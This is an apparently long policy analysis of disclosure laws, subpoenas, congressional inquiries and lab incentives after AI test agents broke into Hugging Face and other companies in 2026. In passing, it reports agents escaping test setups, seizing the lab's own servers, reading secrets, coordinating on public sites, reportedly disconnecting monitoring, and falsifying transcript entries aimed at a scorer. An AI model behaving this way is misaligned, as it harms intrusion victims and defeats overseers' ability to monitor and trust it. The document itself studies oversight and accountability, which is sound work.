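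Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Wijk and colleagues reported the falsified transcript entries on 26 August. Snow was probably right about deaths and damage, but the office then had good reason to look at the deception clause again, though the entries were small and aimed at the scorer and may not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

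If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until about 4 August to report, counting from 20 July, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face. It announced that it was responsible on 21 July, so the public learned more, and sooner, than the law would have required. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The summary could accurately report no critical safety incidents in 2026.

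Confidentiality also makes the law hard to evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Irregular, the testing contractor, had no duty to report under SB 53 because the law applies only to companies that train the largest models. Irregular and Hugging Face could both have reported voluntarily, because the confidential portal that developers use is also open to the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to it. The state must review reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public.

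SB 53 gives the state some power even when no incident is reportable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the state would need OpenAI's records to prove that OpenAI broke its own framework.

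OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A lower damage threshold would help, but the state could also make unauthorized access to another organization's systems a separate trigger for reporting. That would cover the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models without anyone having to estimate the damage.

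### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act was not in force in July, and it probably wouldn't have applied if it had been. The version that the New York State Senate first passed had a broader trigger. It included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A lawyer could have made a strong case that the July attack qualified under that version. In March 2026 the state replaced it with one that uses California's main definitions, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

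The deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. The new office can also make rules, including ones that require follow-up reports. Follow-ups would be valuable, because OpenAI's account changed so much between July and August. But an incident that doesn't meet the definition won't produce a first report or a follow-up.

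### Europe

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its effects, such as a death, serious harm to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused to, also covers a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for reporting one. Of the AI-specific rules, this one most closely fits what happened at Hugging Face. If it applied, OpenAI's first report was due by about 25 July.

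The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI could argue that the attack was exempt. That argument would be much weaker for the rest, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers only on 2 August 2026, so OpenAI faced little immediate risk in July if it wrongly treated the attack as exempt.

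The GDPR puts the main duty to report on the victim, here Hugging Face, which has many European users and an office in Paris. If the company already knew that the agents had reached personal data when it cut them off on 13 July, its 72 hours to report ended on 16 July, the day of its first public post. That post left open whether customer data was affected, so the company may have had good reason to think the 72 hours had not started. It could also have reported in stages.

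A GDPR notice would help establish what data the agents reached and how many people it concerned. It wouldn't show whether an AI carried out the breach, because the duty to notify is the same whoever the intruder was.

### Shareholders and critical infrastructure

Only the US securities rules in the table make a company's whole report public. They apply to listed companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Modal and Irregular were all private in July. Meta and JFrog are listed, but the rules concern incidents that endanger a listed company's own systems or data. Meta's model broke into someone else's systems, and OpenAI was running its own copy of JFrog's software, so neither Meta nor JFrog had an obvious duty to file.

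Arámburo and Khanna (2026), in *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, described OpenAI as "IPO-bound". Once listed, OpenAI would have to consider whether an event like that of 19 July, when agents read 956 secrets from its internal store, was material to investors. This rule would not cover an attack by its agents on another company unless the attack also put OpenAI's own systems or data at risk. OpenAI might still have to disclose such an attack to investors as a legal or business risk.

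The US critical-infrastructure law passed in 2022, but companies don't have to report incidents under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. The draft rule covered larger companies in sectors that include information technology, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' takeover of its own servers if a similar rule had been in force. Outsiders would still have learned little, because the law exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests.

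### The clock starts only when someone looks

Most of these deadlines start when a company discovers or understands an incident, so a lab that never searches its transcripts can go years without having to report one. None of the deadlines in the table required Anthropic to search. Its July search found break-ins going back to April but missed one from January, which went unnoticed until August.

A victim has no reporting deadline until it notices the intrusion. On 27 July, Anthropic, whose model had carried out the break-ins, notified the organizations affected by those it had found by then. If one of them was subject to the GDPR and learned from that notice that it had lost personal data, its 72 hours to report the breach would have started then and ended on 30 July, up to three months after the intrusion.

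The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies ask whether their contracts with model providers and testing firms require notice of incidents that start in the vendor's environment. Such a clause would help a lab whose contractor discovers a problem, as OpenAI's did, but not a company that merely shares its name with a fictional target, because that company has no contract with anyone involved.

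### The attorneys general

In their August letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of records but did not require it to hand over any documents. The records included material about earlier break-ins, the unreleased model, staff complaints about testing, and everyone with knowledge of these subjects. The officials warned that failing to preserve them could lead to court sanctions in a lawsuit. They also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and asked it to stop this kind of test until it could show that the testing was safe.

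It is also not independent evidence about the attack, because its account comes from press stories and the companies' own posts. It states as fact that Hugging Face called the FBI, although the Reuters story it links to relied on one unnamed source for this.

Alabama went further on 20 August. The Alabama Attorney General's office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, with a deadline of 10:00 on 14 September. Several would settle questions that OpenAI's public reports left open:

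- every network, website, account and credential involved, which would include the name of Organization 1 and the public sites the agents used
- all material on how and when OpenAI became aware of the intrusion
- all documents about the tests that led to it, which should include the prompt
- all documents about any other unauthorized access by an OpenAI model
- enough documents to establish everyone's losses

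The subpoena covers any unauthorized access by OpenAI's agents during July 2026, including the attack on OpenAI's own systems that the company's agreement with METR and Redwood had excluded. It also identifies OpenAI's and Hugging Face's posts by the date each version was online, which is sensible because both companies had updated their posts.

Whoever compiles OpenAI's response must swear that the search was diligent and complete and that nobody has concealed or falsified anything. OpenAI must list any document it withholds as legally privileged, with its date, author and subject. Alabama might therefore not get to read the findings from CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI's lawyers, but it would learn which documents exist.

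The subpoena's format rules suit emails better than transcripts. Alabama wants most documents as single-page images, with no more than 1,000 in a folder. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts used by Wijk and colleagues average a million tokens each, they would fill about two million pages, or nearly 2,000 folders, at 500 words a page. Alabama also accepts databases in their original form, which would be far easier to search, but its staff would still need help reading the transcripts, as METR's researchers did.

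The most troubling request is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the request has no date limit. These employees could be excellent witnesses to what OpenAI knew before the attack. But to answer, OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics, less than three weeks after Alabama and 14 other states told it to protect whistleblowers. Alabama could have asked for the complaints first and then requested names only where it needed them.

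The subpoena is based on Alabama's consumer protection law, which concerns deceptive business practices, so OpenAI could ask a court to narrow it by arguing that many of the records have little to do with Alabama consumers. Anyone can read the questions on the attorney general's website, but OpenAI was to send its answers to an assistant attorney general in Montgomery, and the subpoena includes no commitment to publish them.

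California's November lawsuit may make more information public. Each side can demand records from the other, and anything they file in court is normally public unless a judge seals it.

### What Congress asked for

Members of Congress sent OpenAI at least five letters between 31 July and 9 September. In the earliest, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing. Briefings are often private, so one could inform the subcommittee but not the public.

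On 10 August, 29 House members asked OpenAI to release its logs publicly and answer 23 questions by 24 August, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a follow-up, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because it contained no logs and mostly pointed to existing reports and OpenAI's conference talk. The unanswered questions included:

- how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorized internet access during training or tests
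- whether someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported
- what the task prompt was
- what had become of the credentials and data that the agents took
- whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any other government agency

An OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. Casar wrote that the reply to Congress named no agency. Both accounts can be true, but naming the agency and the date would have given reporters something to check.

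The claim in Casar's letter that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July also needs checking. It is right about June, but OpenAI says that after the July alert it took the affected server offline and resumed hacking tests two days later. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI resumed too soon.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published another letter on 9 September, with a deadline of 24 September. It cites outside researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and cut off access. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI learned of the site and requested a list of every site its agents had used to coordinate. The researchers had found the posts on the open web, without relying on any reporting law.

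Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry that same week. He asked 16 questions and requested that, by 1 October, OpenAI provide internal communications and technical records and explain its decisions. He said the company had "redacted many important details", according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. When Kapko asked about the inquiry, OpenAI pointed to its investigation and its "detailed report" but did not promise further records.

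Although Hawley described his letter as part of an investigation, it was not a subpoena, and OpenAI could legally refuse to answer. But knowingly making a material false statement to an authorized congressional investigation is a federal crime, so a written answer to Hawley would be somewhat better evidence than a blog post. Mission Local reported in September, before Hawley's deadline, that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

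These letters have still been useful because they put precise questions on the public record, so readers can compare them with OpenAI's answers and see what it avoided. OpenAI's reply to Casar added little about the attack, but it showed that the company would not voluntarily release its logs or its prompt.

### Could auditors see the logs?

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would by now have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies' safety practices. SB 53 left out the audit requirement. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident.

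Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The federal government is relying on a voluntary White House accord from September 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may sign contracts before they know the standards.

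Hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee access to incident logs. An auditor can check whether a company has a procedure for handling incidents by reading it, interviewing staff and looking at a few examples that the company picks. That might confirm that OpenAI had an on-call team in June without revealing that the team had let a dangerous test continue. To find that out, the auditor would need to see alerts that staff had already dealt with, choose which transcripts to read, and compare them with network logs.

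Since the accord is voluntary, each auditor's access will probably depend on its contract. Companies could publish the contract terms on access and redaction without revealing secrets. An auditor's conclusions would be much more credible if readers knew it had chosen which incidents to sample.

Auditors also need labs to have kept the records. By the time Illinois's audits begin, the transcripts from July 2026 will be about 18 months old. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the information that developers redact from documents they publish under the law, not the transcripts of an intrusion. The attorneys general's letter and Alabama's subpoena protect OpenAI's records of the July attack, but not another lab's records of a break-in that nobody has found yet.

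## How incentives shape what labs and victims disclose

Toner (2026) pointed out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no policy on frontier AI risk required OpenAI or Hugging Face to tell the public about the July attack. When disclosure is voluntary, what a company says depends partly on what it expects to gain or lose.

### Who gains from speaking

A lab that admits its model broke into another company risks lawsuits, new rules and awkward questions. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta dated two days after Meta's admission. The letter also mentioned the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but could not mention those by Google's models, which were still secret.

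OpenAI had more at stake than most because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that’s costing OpenAI*, reports that the company had spent 3 million hours of AI chip time on its investigation by early August, worth between $4 million and $15 million. A former employee told Forlini that friends still at OpenAI had stopped talking about the incident. A lab may also want to protect trade secrets, since a full account of why a model misbehaved would reveal how the lab trained it.

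Labs also have reasons to disclose intrusions. According to Forlini, many people praised OpenAI's candor after its conference talk. Investors would probably forgive an incident more easily if they heard about it before buying shares than if they heard afterward. A model that can break into a well-defended company is also impressive, which helps a lab that sells models to security teams.

Victims worry about losing customers and being sued. They may also depend on the lab. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work, and OpenAI's announcement included a grateful quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Delangue also asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defenses, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A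 company hoping for that much help has reason both to be polite to the lab and to keep pressing it.

Victims can excuse ordinary security failures by emphasizing how unusual the attacker was. Hugging Face said in its first post that the attack differed from anything it had handled before. Its later timeline was more modest, and Willison quotes its conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

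Hugging Face also had a commercial incentive. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the company benefits when open-weight models look good. It adds that Delangue reposted commentary about the "heroic stand" of GLM-5.2, although the model had only analyzed the logs afterward.

Security vendors profit from alarm. Gambit announced its findings about Mexico together with a funding round. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to promote open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. A vendor's interest is a reason to check its claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, but it still reported that most of the agents' attempts had failed.

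### When silence is cheaper

A simple model of the decision is that a company discloses an incident when

*C* < *p* × *E*

Here *C* is the company's cost of disclosing the incident, *p* is the chance that it comes out anyway, and *E* is the company's cost if it does. *E* is normally larger than *C*, because people punish a cover-up as well as the original failure. The figures below are invented amounts, in millions of dollars, for a lab whose model has broken into another company.

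| | Victim saw the intrusion | Victim did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of disclosing (*C*) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that it comes out anyway (*p*) | 80% | 2% |
| Cost if it comes out (*E*) | 30 | 30 |
| Expected cost of silence (*p* × *E*) | 24 | 0.6 |
| Cheaper choice | Disclose | Stay silent |

With these figures, the lab should disclose once the chance of exposure passes 10/30, or about 33%. The chance may stay below that even after a victim notices the intrusion, because the victim also has to work out whose model carried it out. Staying silent became much riskier for OpenAI on 20 July, when it learned that Hugging Face had the name of one of its servers.

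The chance that someone reveals an intrusion also grows with the number of people who know about it. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A lab that has told its contractor and the victims therefore has more reason to disclose the intrusion publicly.

Severity makes the result less comfortable. Suppose that an incident does the same damage whenever the public hears of it, and that a cover-up adds a fixed penalty *K*, so that *E* = *C* + *K*. The company then discloses only if *C* < *p*(*C* + *K*), which rearranges to

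*C* < *pK* / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 50% and *K* is 20, the limit is 20, so the company discloses an incident that would cost it 10 and hides one that would cost it 40. Serious incidents may be harder to hide, which would make the company more likely to disclose them, but a company that readily admits small failures could still be hiding large ones.

The reasoning above leaves out any benefit to the lab from disclosure. If an admission makes the lab look honest or its model look powerful, those benefits reduce *C*, perhaps to below zero. The lab would then disclose even an incident that nobody else could have discovered.

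### What studies of hidden breaches found

The best evidence comes from ordinary cyberattacks on listed companies. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarize their study of attacks from 2010 to 2015. They compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies kept quiet about until an outsider, such as a customer or the hackers, revealed them.

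| Average fall in share value | Company disclosed at once | Outsiders revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Over three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The researchers concluded that companies hide their worse attacks. Investors might instead have been punishing the concealment, but the companies' own damage estimates also indicated that the hidden attacks were worse, as did an index based on the type of data stolen, the number of records and the source of the breach. The formula predicts that companies will hide worse attacks when a cover-up adds a fixed penalty. The study can't include attacks that never became public, so it provides little evidence about them.

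Amir, Levi and Livne also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already see a 40% chance that one has happened. In their model, investors mark down a silent company's shares because it may be hiding something, so a manager with only a minor attack to report does better by reporting it. The 40% is the level of suspicion at which disclosure starts to benefit the manager, unlike the 33% in the example above, which is the chance that an outsider finds out.

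Lawsuits can both discourage and encourage disclosure. The researchers thought that fear of being sued was probably the real reason for most silence, because a lawsuit follows almost every disclosure. Yet the companies that disclosed were more often in industries with a high risk of litigation. Both can be true, because lawsuits make disclosure and failed cover-ups more damaging to a company.

Legal duties to report attacks seem to help somewhat. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when disclosure was more a matter of judgment, but were less likely to do so when state law clearly required a report.

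But a company facing a disclosure deadline can lie about when it discovered a breach. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, examined insiders' share sales around the stated discovery dates of 250 serious incidents from 2010 to 2021. Sales rose sharply in the ten days before that date and then returned to normal, with no matching rise at similar companies that had never had an incident. About 24% of the incidents had extra sales, averaging around $1 million. Some executives probably knew about the breach earlier than their companies admitted, though the sales can't prove it in any single case. The pattern was more common when the breach was severe and the company faced a deadline.

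Brau, Itkonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Web and Capital Markets*, looked for breaches that companies never disclosed, using records of offers to sell companies' data on hidden websites. For 215 disclosed breaches, such offers peaked three to four months before the announcement. The researchers also found similar peaks with no announcement afterward. They call these "shadow breaches" and found them about as common as the disclosed ones.

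That would mean companies disclose only around half of such breaches, but the estimate is uncertain because criminals sometimes advertise old or fake data, and a company can't disclose a breach it hasn't noticed. Two of the five authors work for the firm that supplied the records, which sells this kind of monitoring. One case in the study is more convincing. Thieves used the file-transfer product MOVEit to take data belonging to 30 companies on the New York Stock Exchange at about the same time. The first of these companies to disclose the theft did so four to five months later, and the largest group of them took more than a year.

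None of these studies covers a lab whose model broke into someone else's systems. The lab probably has a better chance of keeping the intrusion secret than a company whose stolen data is for sale, so the studies may understate how tempted such a lab would be to stay silent.

### The order of the 2026 disclosures

| Date | Company | Admission | Who else knew something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An unknown AI agent system broke in | The attacker's owner, for all it knew |
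| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own | Hugging Face, which had the server name |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three incidents | Irregular and two of the victims |
| 4 August | OpenAI | A break-in during an Irregular test | Irregular |
| 5 August | Meta | A break-in during an Irregular test | Irregular and a reporter's sources |
| 18 September | Google | Three break-ins during an Irregular test | The Wall Street Journal |

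Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Google knew by July, according to Willison. Google said nothing while three competitors admitted to break-ins in the same contractor's tests, and confirmed its own only when The Wall Street Journal asked. It said it had not disclosed them because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Anthropic, by contrast, had cited a model that stopped as grounds for optimism in a public post.

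Meta also disclosed the break-in after a leak. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported it from unnamed sources, and Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* shows that Mann's report preceded Meta's statement. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that Meta made the admission a day after launching a coding agent. Meta may have been waiting for the launch, but the leak is enough to explain the timing.

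Anthropic is harder to explain. The two victims it had reached had not noticed anything, so silence looked cheap. At least four explanations fit what it did:

- Anthropic thought the public ought to know.
- It had told Irregular and the victims three days earlier, and expected the story to leak.
- OpenAI had already taken the worst of the publicity, so an admission cost less than it would have a month before.
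- It expected to compare well. Anthropic's post stressed that it had found the incidents through its own review and that Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

All four explanations predict a post at the end of July. Comparing Anthropic with Google helps a little. Google used the same contractor in the same summer and stayed silent, so fear of leaks and less damaging timing don't seem to be enough on their own to explain the post. But the incidents also differed in severity, since Claude had reached a database of live records and had published malware. Two companies are too few to show whether Anthropic was more honest or had more to explain.

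OpenAI has voluntarily disclosed a great deal, but its disclosures have gaps. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that the company didn't have to publish so much detail or let outside researchers in, and that the researchers' report made the story look worse. But outsiders revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a registry of software written in Ruby, in May. Outsiders also found the agents' messages on public wikis. OpenAI may not have known about every case, so the gaps don't necessarily mean it hid anything.

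The public record also omits incidents that stay secret, and it can't show how many there are. The same record could mean that about nine incidents stay hidden for each known one, if one in ten becomes public, or that only about one stays hidden for every nine known, if nine in ten do.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

Alderson wrote in July, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, that most commentary seemed to treat the Hugging Face case as a marketing stunt. Calling it a stunt can mean that OpenAI invented or staged the attack, or that the attack was real and OpenAI described it in a flattering way. These claims need very different evidence, and people on both sides of the argument have often confused them.

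The three best-known critics objected to how the attack was publicized, without denying that it happened. Timnit Gebru called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", as Combs reported, but she also thought it underplayed how serious the attack was. She objected that OpenAI had presented its own break-in as a partnership with the victim. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He thought the real story was OpenAI's reckless testing of its models. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought the spin was "a little too clean" because both companies came out looking great.

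In *Going rogue*, Häggström criticizes Hedvig Kjellström, a robotics professor in Stockholm, for suggesting to a newspaper that the incident might be a stunt to show off OpenAI's models. After he made this criticism in the Swedish press, readers, including a computer scientist, wrote to him to defend Kjellström's suggestion.

Alderson rejects the idea that the incident was a publicity stunt. Hugging Face published five days before OpenAI and didn't name OpenAI, and Alderson can't see what OpenAI had to gain from headlines about a dangerous AI escaping. The order of the posts is weaker evidence than it looks, since two companies planning a stunt could have arranged it. His better point is that Hugging Face used its post to promote open-weight models and complain that commercial ones had refused to help, which would have been odd for OpenAI to approve.

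Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called the theory that the incident was a PR stunt "ridiculous" because OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, quotes the AI safety communicator Rob Miles, who argues that saying a product commits felonies is a poor way to sell it. Astral Codex Ten argues that OpenAI was unlikely to invent an incident that made it pause training, but admits that this depends on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, having told the full truth about the pause.

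The agents' transcripts, the code recovered from public links and HiddenLayer's files establish that the incident was real. To fake it, hoaxers would have had to make all of this material consistent, file a false police report and keep everyone involved silent through several lawsuits.

The cost of the investigation, the lawsuits and the paused training give a company good reasons not to stage an attack, but they do little to rebut the charge that it describes a real one in flattering terms. After a real attack, the company faces most of them anyway and has a strong incentive to present the story as favorably as it can. Platformer accepts that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm.

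Anyone can check the framing in the announcement itself. OpenAI wrote in the headline that it and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident during model evaluation", without mentioning who broke in. In the text, OpenAI said plainly that its models were responsible. It also referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of how well recent models hack, and invited security teams to apply for access. OpenAI did not mention that the agents had taken over one of its own servers earlier that month, or that staff had let an earlier run continue after an alert.

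The praise for the models proves little by itself, since an honest account would also have had to say they were capable. The omissions are better evidence because they consistently made OpenAI's supervision look better than it was. Gebru and Hutchins were therefore right about the framing. It is harder to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to advertise, as lawyers trying to limit the company's liability could have left much the same gaps. The unreleased model was also a strange thing to advertise, since OpenAI says it never planned to sell it, although GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

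*Should we keep possible OpenAI influence in mind*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether OpenAI might have deliberately left its test setup loose in the hope of seeing something impressive, but says there is no evidence for this. The decision to let the June run continue is consistent with either that or ordinary carelessness. OpenAI's later attempts to block the agents' routes count against the idea that it was deliberate. Internal messages from June could show whether it was.

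### Changing the incentives

The formula also shows how large a remedy would have to be. For the incident that the victim did not see, disclosing costs 10 and silence has an expected cost of only 0.6, so a remedy would have to close a gap of 9.4.

| Remedy on its own | What it would have to achieve | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Protect companies that disclose promptly | Cut the cost of disclosing from 10 to below 0.6 | It may protect careless companies from their victims |
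| Penalize delay | Raise the cost of exposure from 30 to above 500 | Companies may misdate the discovery, or stop looking |
| Make exposure more likely | Raise the chance from 2% to above 33% | Inspectors need access to secrets, and may grow too close to the lab |

US pilots who report an unintentional rule violation to a program run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the program doesn't protect them if they report a crime or an accident. A similar program for AI labs could cover escapes in which a model reached the internet and harmed nobody. It would exclude break-ins, so victims could still sue. But break-ins are the incidents labs most want to hide, and a lab might describe one as a harmless escape to qualify for protection.

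Penalties work badly when detection is unlikely. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would raise the expected cost of silence in this example from $600,000 to $620,000. Much larger fines might make labs avoid discovering incidents, since most deadlines start at discovery. Lin and She's results suggest that some labs would report a later discovery date. Heavy penalties could also discourage useful tests. Beth Barnes of METR, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, argues that OpenAI deserves credit for testing models that rarely refuse, because the tests inform everybody while OpenAI bears the risk of an embarrassing incident, which it could have avoided by testing less.

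Raising the chance of exposure looks more promising, because the other remedies depend on it. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggests resident examiners like the regulators who work inside large banks. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted a law giving investigators the kind of access that the US transport safety board has after a plane crash. Such investigators could help once an incident was known, but examiners already on site might find one that the lab had kept quiet. Examiners would need the expertise to read agents' transcripts, but few people have it, and many of them work for the labs or hope to. Protecting whistleblowers is cheaper and also raises the chance of exposure, but it helps only if an employee has noticed something.

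Labs could also share incidents with each other in confidence. A lab that learned of the fault in Irregular's tests would know which of its own transcripts to search, without waiting for a competitor's blog post. Sharing would probably not have prevented this summer's known break-ins, though, because the labs found them only afterward. Competition authorities might object if the labs also used the channel to agree on what to tell the public. And a lab that had told its competitors could claim to have disclosed the incident responsibly while the public, and perhaps the victim, still knew nothing.
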